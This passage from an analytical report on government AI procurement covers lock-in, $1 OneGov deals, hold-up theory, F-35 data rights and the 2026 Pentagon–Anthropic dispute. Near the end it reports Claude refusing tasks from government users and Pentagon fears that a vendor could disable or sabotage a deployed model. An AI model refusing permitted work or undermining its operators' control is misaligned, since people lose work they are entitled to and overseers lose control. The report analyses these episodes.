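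Free services can start the cycle, just as discounts can. In the early 2020s Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the US government, according to AllMind AI's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, which summarises work by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft gave agencies temporary free upgrades to its more expensive security products, along with consultants to install them. Former employees told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to keep the products and start paying when the free period ended, because replacing them would be so much trouble. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent White House request after a series of cyberattacks. The former employees' accounts are good evidence of what the sales staff expected. They do not show whether agencies ended up paying more than they would have paid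 a rival, and the agencies did get better security in the meantime.

When a buyer holds only one competition, at the start of a long contract, the losing bidders have a strong reason to challenge the result. The Pentagon's JEDI contract was to give a single company up to $10 billion of cloud work over as long as ten years. Microsoft won it in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work a few months later. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and replaced it in December 2022 with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which lets Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

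A multi-vendor contract keeps opening prices competitive but does little to reduce switching costs. JWCC gives the Pentagon four approved vendors, so a new project can always attract more than one bid. Once a project is running on one of the clouds, however, moving it costs about as much as it would have under the single-vendor JEDI contract.

### One-dollar AI and what came after

The US government's OneGov deals closely resemble the first period of the model, with four companies competing for the same customer at prices near zero. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could each have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Within days it added Claude for all three branches of government, also for $1. Google's Gemini came next at $0.47 per agency, and in September GSA added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, at $0.42.

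The offers spread AI through the government quickly. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). A few weeks before the three best-known deals expired, buyers still had little idea what would follow. A reseller said on its Gemini page only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and the page for Claude gave no renewal terms. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal. She thought the main danger was habit, since most people stay with a tool to avoid the trouble of switching. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract.

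Ask Sage, a competitor whose product gives agencies a choice of models, protested against the deals early on. According to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, it argued that a tiny first-year price with no clear price for later years could reduce competition in those years. Ask Sage had an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument matches the two-period model.

The outcome in autumn 2026 was milder than the warnings.

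| Model | 2025 offer | Terms after the first offer expired |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off token prices until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | One-month extension, then 40% off token prices |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, until 28 February 2027 |

GSA announced in September that OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order and no access fee. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). For a million users, that fee would have come to $180 million a year. Anthropic's terms are similar, but its discount is smaller (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google kept its price at 47 cents, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) notes that this was its second extension.

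Agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude heavily will still see their bills rise enormously, because they were paying almost nothing before. A hypothetical agency where 10,000 people each use $20 of tokens a month at list price would pay $1.2 million a year after a 50 per cent discount, up from one dollar. But these renewal prices are well below what the vendors charge other customers, so the increase is a return towards ordinary prices rather than the overcharge the model predicts. One likely reason is that agencies had several vendors' tools at once, so the vendors still had to compete for their business. Google, at least, is still charging first-period prices.

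The announced discounts are percentages off a list price that the vendor sets, and an agency's bill also depends on how many tokens each task consumes. Gartner, an analyst firm cited by FedScoop, complains that vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. The government says OneGov's AI deals have saved it about $1.4 billion. If that figure compares promotional prices with list prices, it overstates the benefit, because agencies would have bought far less at list price. The new terms are only about two months old, so it is too early to tell whether agencies will cut back their use.

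The clearest sign of lock-in so far comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the cheap deal about to end, it announced that it would extend the service without competitive bidding while it prepared a competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's justification that it required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Yet any leading model can do the tasks it listed, such as chat, drafting and summarising. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence. The award is meant to be temporary, so the test of lock-in will be whether another vendor can win the competition that follows.

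### When the vendor retires the model

AI vendors regularly force their customers to switch models, whereas cloud providers and mainframe makers mostly let customers keep using what they had bought. OpenAI, for example, offered developers a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its API that July, after three months' notice. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice. An agency that uses a model to help decide benefit claims may need most of that time just to rerun its tests.

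Forced migration changes the arithmetic of a renewal. Let m be what an agency must spend to move to its own vendor's next model. Staying now costs p + m and leaving costs the rival's price plus s, so the incumbent can charge at most

p = 100 + s − m.

With s at 60 and m at 25, the ceiling falls from 160 to 135. The agency also has to spend 25 on migration, so its total is still 160. The vendor has lost some leverage, but the agency saves nothing because the difference has gone on repeated work.

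This gives vendors a good reason to make each new model behave like the last, just as IBM kept more of its customers once its machines were compatible. If m fell to zero, the agency would avoid the migration work, but the vendor could charge the full 160 again. When a model is retired, though, agencies have to rerun their tests anyway, so they can test a rival's model at the same time for little extra money. A purchasing office could time its competitions to coincide with retirements if the vendor gives enough notice.

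### Are models easier to swap than clouds?

The usual reply to these worries is that a model API is much simpler than a cloud. With a basic API, each request contains everything the model needs to answer it, so nothing has to stay on the vendor's machines. A cloud customer may have years of files and dozens of connected services with one provider. Lu and colleagues still list long-term lock-in among the risks of buying through an API, but for simple requests the risk is small.

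The health department has shown that such a swap is possible. Its Food and Drug Administration ran a chatbot called Elsa on Claude and began moving it to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A few months later, the department declared Claude irreplaceable elsewhere in its work. The two cases probably differ because Elsa is the agency's own application, so staff can keep using it while engineers change the model behind it. Elsewhere in the department, staff use Claude directly, and a change of vendor would take away the tool they know.

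Switching models can also mean switching clouds, because agencies often buy a model through the cloud that already holds their data. If the model they would prefer is available only on another cloud, they have to move the data or pay to send it back and forth, so they face the old switching costs again.

Agents make the comparison with clouds even closer. An agent that works on a case for weeks needs a memory of what it has done, permission to use the agency's systems, and the corrections staff have given it. If these build up on the vendor's platform, leaving becomes harder the longer the agency uses the product. Klotz expects software vendors to deepen switching costs in this way, by personalising their products with AI and building them into customers' work. An agency's switching cost might rise from 5, when it only sent requests, to 60 after two years of using agents. The most its vendor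 could charge would then rise from 105 to 160 with no change to the contract.

The vendor also learns from this use. According to an article in Lawfare, a site on national-security law and policy, prompts and the answers that users accept or reject can reveal what an agency is working on and what it may need next. The vendor can use this information to set prices and write its next proposal. Its rivals have nothing comparable, so they may lose the next competition even if their models are just as good.

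Switching costs depend largely on where the agent's memory is kept. Instructions, case notes and records of corrections are mostly text, which another vendor's model can read. An agency that stores them in its own database can keep them when it changes vendors, though it will still have to test how the new agent behaves. Agencies can insist on this arrangement much more easily before the first contract than at renewal.

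Lock-in is a weaker argument for building a frontier model than it may appear. An overcharge of $60 million would not pay for a training run that costs hundreds of millions. A government with 50 such contracts could lose $3 billion, which would more than cover the training run. But to escape the overcharges by building, it would have to move all 50 agencies to its own model, and at $60 million each that would also cost $3 billion. An agency already using a vendor would face switching costs whether it moved to the state's model or to another vendor's. The savings would come only in later periods, and by then the agencies would have built their work around the state's model and would face similar costs to leave it.

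## Hold-up: how bargaining after the fact distorts investment

In the two-period model of lock-in, a buyer who overpays at renewal has usually underpaid at the start, and the two often offset each other. The outcome is worse if the buyer foresees the later bargaining and decides not to invest at all. For example, a tax agency might leave its procedures unchanged because it expects the vendor to take most of the savings from improving them.

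Hold-up occurs when one party waits until the other has made an investment specific to their relationship, then uses that investment to extract better terms. Lock-in makes hold-up possible, but a locked-in buyer may never suffer it if the contract fixes the terms and the vendor keeps to them. Hold-up also differs from a refusal to sell. A vendor that withdraws because it objects to how an army uses its model, or because its own government forbids the sale, isn't bargaining, and no payment will bring it back. Outsiders can't always tell the two apart, since hold-up also involves a threat to stop supplying. A fixed price protects a buyer against some kinds of hold-up, but not against a vendor's refusal to sell.

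In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) started from the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's value that depends on the present relationship. Once a firm has invested, its partner can demand almost all of the quasi-rent. Like Williamson, Klein and colleagues therefore expected firms with very specialised assets to merge rather than rely on contracts. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Klein (1988) called this danger the "hold-up" potential of such investments.

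People inside one organisation can hold each other up too. For example, the only engineer who understands a ministry's model can ask for a large raise. So an economist who recommends ownership as the remedy for hold-up has to explain what ownership changes.

### An investment that never happens

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) offered an explanation that became the basis of the property-rights theory of the firm. Applied to AI, it begins with an agency and a vendor signing an incomplete contract. Each then makes investments that the contract cannot require, because no court could check them. An agency can promise to assign ten people to reorganising its casework, but no court could enforce a promise that they will do it well. Later the parties discover they need something the contract doesn't cover, and they renegotiate.

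Each side knows what it would have if the talks failed. A common assumption is that the two sides split equally whatever agreement adds to that. If V is the value of an investment when they cooperate, f is what the agency could get from it alone and g is what the vendor could get from it alone, the agency receives

f + (V − f − g)/2.

Suppose an agency could spend $40 million reorganising its casework around a vendor's model and save $70 million, a net gain of $30 million. The new way of working needs permission for AI agents to act on cases, which the contract doesn't mention. Without the vendor's consent, the agency saves nothing. Both f and g are zero, so renegotiation gives the agency half of the $70 million, or $35 million. It has already spent $40 million, so it ends up $5 million worse off, and an agency that foresees this won't invest.

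The vendor loses as well, since it would have earned 35 and now earns nothing. It would be willing to promise in advance to take only 20, which would leave the agency with a profit of 10. But it is hard to write a binding promise about a request that nobody can yet describe, and once the agency has spent its money, the vendor does better by taking 35. An opening discount doesn't help either if the agency gets it whether or not it reorganises. The vendor could pay part of the 40 directly, which might work for a server room but not for officials' time and attention. An auditor looking for hold-up would find a pilot project that never grew and no overcharge, because the agency never made the investment.

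### What holding the weights changes

Grossman and Hart divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights, so the owner decides how the asset is used whenever the contract does not cover the case. Ownership raises f because the owner can keep using the asset if the other party withdraws.

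An agency that reaches a model through an API has no such fallback. Suppose instead that it has the weights on its own machines and may go on using them. If talks fail, it can still run the current version and save 40 of the possible 70. An agreement adds 30, and the agency gets half of that, for a total of

40 + 30/2 = 55.

The agency now invests and makes a profit of 15. A fallback worth only 10 would let it break even, since 10 + 60/2 = 40. A mediocre open-weight model could therefore keep the investment from losing money, provided the reorganised casework can run on it. A fixed termination payment of 10 would not, because the agency could claim it without reorganising anything.

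State ownership can reduce the vendor's incentive to invest. Suppose the vendor could spend 25 adapting its model to casework, which would add 40 to the model's value for the agency. If the vendor keeps the weights, it can sell the improvement elsewhere for 20 if the agency refuses its terms. It therefore expects to receive 20 plus half of the remaining 20, or 30, and invests. If the state owns the weights and the vendor can't use them for anyone else, the vendor expects only 20 and doesn't invest. Grossman and Hart regard some distortion of this kind as inevitable, because when one party buys residual rights, the other loses them. They conclude that one firm should buy another when its own management gains more from control than the other firm's management loses.

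Unlike a factory, weights can be copied, so both parties can have them. The table compares the results, assuming the two investments are separate bargains.

| Who can run the weights | Agency invests | Vendor invests | Joint gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | No | Yes | 15 |
| State only | Yes | No | 30 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 45 |

The numbers in this example are invented, and state ownership beats vendor ownership only because the agency's investment is worth more than the vendor's. With a frontier model, the vendor's investment will usually be worth more, because its research and training serve customers all over the world. A state takeover would therefore put far more at risk than one agency's casework. A licensed copy avoids most of this conflict and costs much less than training a model. The hold-up argument therefore gives states a stronger reason to secure a model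 they can run when negotiations fail than to build their own.

However, a copy gets older, and the vendor may refuse to provide one for fear of a leak. If the licence ends whenever the parties fall out, the agency's fallback is worth nothing, although contract terms such as escrow can help. More generally, *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises property-rights models for assuming that owners can enforce their residual control perfectly. A state might have every legal right to a set of weights and still depend on the vendor's engineers to run them well. The 40 in the example would then be closer to 10, or to zero.

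### When the state holds up the vendor

Vendors make specific investments too. Suppose a company could spend $60 million on a version of its model for classified networks, worth $100 million to the government and nothing to anyone else. The government is the only possible buyer, a position economists call monopsony. If the two sides bargain as equals once the version exists, they split the $100 million and the company gets $50 million, which is less than it spent. Expecting this, the company either doesn't build it or asks for money in advance.

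Governments can also pressure vendors in ways that no private customer can. They can blacklist a company, which may scare off customers who had no part in the dispute. They can pass laws that compel it to accept orders, or change the security rules after it has paid to meet the old ones. In 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US administration told agencies to stop using the company's products, and investments made for those customers immediately lost value. Ordinary US federal contracts also let the government end them for its own convenience, paying for the work done but not for the profits the vendor expected.

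A vendor that fears this treatment can sell the government the product it sells everyone else, adapted as little as possible. It can also charge more to cover the risk or stay away. Defence officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that demanding too many rights to a contractor's designs can raise costs and lead contractors to refuse to bid (*Weapon System Sustainment*, 2025).

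Unreliable funding can also discourage suppliers from investing. The makers of the F-35 fighter's engine blame past underfunding for the shortage of manufacturing capacity, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). That explanation serves their interests, but the budget figures make it plausible. The programme office estimated that keeping the aircraft flying would cost about $50.8 billion from 2027 to 2031, but the armed services had budgeted $38.1 billion. The 2027 budget request later covered nearly all of the estimate, but a supplier that had added capacity before then would have been relying on planned funding to increase.

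Host states have the most power to rewrite the terms after a vendor has invested. A US administration can threaten an American laboratory's whole business, whereas Iceland can do little more than cancel its subscription. India and the European Union fall somewhere in between, because a company would be reluctant to lose access to their markets. This power is a problem for a state that wants vendors to invest, because the more easily a government can rewrite the terms, the less a vendor can rely on them.

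### Missing data for the F-35

The F-35 shows what can happen when a state buys a complicated machine without the means to maintain it. The Pentagon lacked the technical data (drawings, repair instructions and source code) that an owner needs to maintain the aircraft without the manufacturer. This data does for an aircraft roughly what weights and documentation do for an AI model.

Lockheed Martin won the F-35 contract in 2001, when the Pentagon favoured an approach called Total System Performance Responsibility, which gave contractors more freedom and less supervision in the hope of better management. According to Janes, Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, concluded that it instead institutionalised dependence on a single vendor. *US Air Force wants to avoid F-35 mistakes on sixth-gen fighter* (Military Times, 2023) quotes Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, calling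 the result "a perpetual monopoly".

The price of data depends heavily on when a government asks for it. In Inside Defense's *Lessons learned from F-35*, the Air Force's acquisition chief explains that companies are forthcoming while they are competing for a contract and more likely to name a high price once they have built the product. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, then head of the F-35 programme, estimated that getting the programme's missing data would cost around half a billion dollars. He also said the problem was delivery rather than rights, while Lockheed said it provided all the rights its contracts required, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants $500M to get data to manage F-35 parts*. Both statements can be true, because a government may be entitled to use a drawing and still have to pay for its delivery.

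In 2014 GAO recommended that the programme work out which data it owned, what other data it needed and how much that would cost. The programme released its intellectual property strategy in July 2025. In the meantime, programme officials told GAO that the price of data and long negotiations with vendors had kept many planned maintenance projects from starting. This is the closest real example of the agency that doesn't spend its 40.

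The effects on readiness were easier to see. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55 per cent of the time, and more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. Military maintainers lack the data to fix significant corrosion without contractors, and there are too few contractors to meet the need. The availability rate fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent by fiscal year 2025.

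Besides missing data, the programme office attributed the decline to too few spare parts, slow repair depots, years of underinvestment in maintenance and a complicated arrangement among partner countries. Air Force officials added that software delays had left some new aircraft unable to fly missions when they arrived. GAO doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

The contracts show the effect of bargaining power more directly. From 2020 to 2023 the programme office paid Lockheed over $114 million in incentive fees for readiness and the supply of parts, while both generally stagnated or got worse. Lockheed could earn a readiness fee with performance well below what the armed services required. Officials told GAO this was partly because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". The two sides also adjusted Lockheed's scores to account for events outside its control, such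 as delays caused by the military. GAO found these adjustments consistent with the contract, but estimated that Lockheed would have earned about $60 million without them. In 2024 the office lowered one supply target from 82 to 77 per cent, partly to keep Lockheed engaged in talks about the next contract.

The Pentagon's inspector general also criticised the 2024 contract for omitting the services' readiness requirements. The department rejected the recommendation to add them or obtain waivers, saying it couldn't change the contract without lengthy negotiations.

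### Replacing the F-35's logistics software

The aircraft's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) is a closer parallel to an AI service. Its more than 65 applications help squadrons plan missions, order parts and decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. All F-35 data pass through a single central computer unit that Lockheed owns, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020).

In September 2019 the software had about 4,700 open deficiencies, 22 per cent of them in the two most serious categories. Lockheed was fixing faults faster than before, but testers and users were finding new ones even faster. In 2020 the government was negotiating with the company over a repayment of $183 million to $303 million for ALIS defects, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Contract Management Agency Negotiating with Lockheed Martin*. So the Pentagon had some leverage too, but only over money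 it had already paid.

Defence officials wanted the government to take charge of the redesign, but they had trouble getting the source code from Lockheed. Three efforts were under way by then. The programme office had spent $12.4 million on a study of requirements and designs. The Air Force and Navy had put $15.8 million into a project called Mad Hatter, where programmers built new applications with maintainers at one base. Lockheed had spent $45 million of its own money on a redesign, more than the other two combined. This fits the theory that control over an asset encourages its owner to invest in it, though three figures are weak evidence. Mad Hatter produced a tool that made the technical manuals far easier to search, but nobody had integrated its applications with the system squadrons were using.

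The Pentagon then decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which it planned to develop jointly with Lockheed and field by 2022 (Defense News, *Congressional watchdog skeptical on new F-35 logistics system*). The new hardware arrived first, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found it still running ALIS software. In *F-35 Lightning II*, its report on fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still described ODIN as the system replacing ALIS and urged the programme to fix security flaws before moving the old software across. Lockheed received a $47.6 million order that included the transition to ODIN (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35*, 2026).

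Some of this delay had causes other than hold-up. ALIS contained 8 million lines of code, and in 2020 Pentagon officials disagreed about how much to keep, how much to run in the cloud and who should be in charge. GAO criticised the department for having no strategy. If the government had owned all the source code, it would still have faced those decisions, but it could much more easily have asked another company to start work.

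### One vehicle, two contracts

The US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle is a better comparison because the Army bought parts of it in different ways. The Army tried repeatedly to obtain unlimited rights to the data for the base vehicle but never did, so in 2024 it gave the original manufacturer a technical support contract without competition, worth about $534 million over five years. A few years earlier, when buying a new gun system for the vehicle, the Army had told bidders that it would favour those offering more data rights. It received a complete technical package for the gun and its integration with the vehicle.

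GAO doesn't say how much of the $534 million the Army would have saved through competition, and a gun requires less documentation than a vehicle. Still, the same army, dealing with the same type of vehicle, got much better terms when it asked during a competition.

Without data rights, even small parts can be hard to replace. For more than ten years, Navy maintainers failed to buy the data for certain radio-frequency cables on the F/A-18 fighter, so only one company can make them. The maintainers considered copying the design or buying a stock of spares, but found both too expensive and now take cables from grounded aircraft.

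GAO chose its five cases partly because they had known data problems, so they can't show how common such problems are. An earlier Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes gives a better idea. Half reported gaps in data or rights that obstructed competition or the military's own maintenance. Nearly half said the prices they were quoted for data, software or licences were not fair and reasonable, though buyers have an interest in calling prices too high.

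A state must also enforce the rights it holds on paper, as critics of the property-rights model would expect. F/A-18 officials rejected about 80 per cent of data deliveries because the contractor had marked them improperly. F-35 officials receive files that are often out of date by the time they review them, so they pay for access to the contractor's live systems. A state that takes delivery of model weights could likewise find them out of date within months and have to pay for access to the vendor's newer models.

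An AI buyer is in a better position than the Pentagon in other respects. Only one company makes the F-35, and the programme is due to run until 2088, whereas several companies sell frontier models and each version lasts about a year. The comparison fits best where an agency has only one approved model, or has built up years of case notes and agent permissions on one vendor's platform.

### Does reputation prevent hold-up?

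Many economists think hold-up models exaggerate the danger, because companies want future business. Coase took this view and disputed the claim that Fisher Body had held up General Motors. A vendor that exploits one ministry may lose that customer and alarm the others.

A small calculation shows when this is enough. Suppose a vendor can gain 35 from a single hold-up, after which the customer leaves, and that staying on good terms brings a profit of 10 a year. If the relationship has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, the expected future profit, ignoring interest, is

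10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40.

The vendor behaves well because the future is worth 40 to it, more than the 35 it would gain from hold-up. If the chance of survival falls to 70 per cent, the future is worth only about 23, and hold-up becomes profitable. A laboratory that is short of cash, or that expects to lose the account anyway, is therefore more dangerous than a prosperous one with a long contract ahead.

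The calculation also assumes that the customer can leave. The Pentagon plans to buy about 1,700 more F-35s and can't get them anywhere else, so it has little to threaten Lockheed with, even though the decades of business they expect to do together should make reputation powerful. By contrast, US agencies already had rival products available when they got mild renewal terms for ChatGPT and Claude in 2026. Reputation and competition would both lead to mild terms, so the prices alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

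Other customers must also be able to recognise a hold-up. They can compare public token prices, but they can't see the terms of a classified contract. Even the agency that signed the contract may not know whether the vendor is raising its price because chips have become scarce or because the agency can't leave. A vendor can also harm an agency without raising the price, by giving the agency's requests low priority, and nobody outside would notice.

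Reputation restrains governments less reliably than companies. An official who saves money by pressing a vendor to accept less can take credit this year, and will probably have left the job by the time the next contract attracts fewer bidders. A new administration may feel no obligation to honour its predecessor's informal agreements. A vendor asked to build a special version for a government therefore has good reason to want much of the money in advance, even from officials it trusts.

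## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to change its terms for military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the administration blacklisted it. The lawsuits that followed made many of the emails, memos and deadlines public, so the case shows in unusual detail how a state bargains with a domestic AI lab over a model it already uses.

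### How the relationship broke down

Claude became available on classified networks in 2024 through Palantir's platform and Amazon's cloud. Judge Rita Lin described most of the later history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the two sides disputed few of the facts. From March 2025, national-security users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

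Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise. The General Services Administration also drafted an "any lawful use" clause.

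Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been exchanging draft terms since December. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later held the inconsistency of these threats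 against the government, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to lose.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Elon Musk's xAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

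Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received it on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by about 1 September.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

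| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Secretary of Defense | Head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it |
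| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |

In California, Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still switch to other AI vendors by lawful means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

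Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon had complained in its risk memo of the company's hostility "through the press". She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a vendor openly insisting on a contract term. Michael, who was also the negotiator, had written the four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

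The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not change, shut down or even access a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

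The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

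Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had refused such tasks from government users more than once. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, so the exclusion did not violate the company's freedom of speech. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

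The majority read "manipulate" and "deny" in section 4713 as requiring no bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing in passages quoted by CCIA that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

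CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case, so its alarm about the ruling is expected. But Henderson's warning is serious, because software licences often limit use. The majority also gave the incidents more weight than Lin did. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

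Both rulings can stand because they concern different decisions under different laws. Section 4713 keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including subcontractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott. The health department could therefore announce in October that it would extend its use of Claude, even though the Pentagon excluded the model. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, since the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from mostly the same events.

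On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Five weeks later the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

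### Who decides what the military may do with a model

The government argues that lawful operations should remain under democratic control. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but neither chooses the executives of an AI company. If a lawful operation depends on a vendor's usage policy, those unelected executives have a say in it.

The limits are also hard to apply in practice, because no contract can define "mass surveillance" precisely enough to settle every case, and an officer may need an answer in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even rare calls like this would be a poor arrangement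 in wartime, and the Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier that didn't require them.

Anthropic agreed that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It defended its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance with different arguments. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude could not do the job reliably, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, but elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide whether to change the law. A company may still decline to sell a product for a use it thinks wrong, as long as the buyer can buy from another company.

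These positions are compatible as long as the parties can stop doing business with each other. The Pentagon can choose a vendor that accepts its terms, and Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the business. Nobody in the California case disputed the Pentagon's right to pick its vendor. Yet Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department used a rarely invoked security law instead of the ordinary procurement channels for winding down a contract.

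The government's lawyers later argued that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael's memo had not mentioned it, and Lin pointed out that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

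### Who held up whom

The Pentagon came closer than Anthropic did to a hold-up, in which one party demands new terms after the other has invested in the relationship. The two limits had been in the policy from the start. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them after the company had obtained its clearance and built a special version of Claude for national-security work.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military and seize a veto over its operations. The Pentagon did depend on Claude for classified work, which gave Anthropic's refusal much of its force. But Anthropic did not ask for more money, and it offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude, which a supplier exploiting a captive customer would be unlikely to do.

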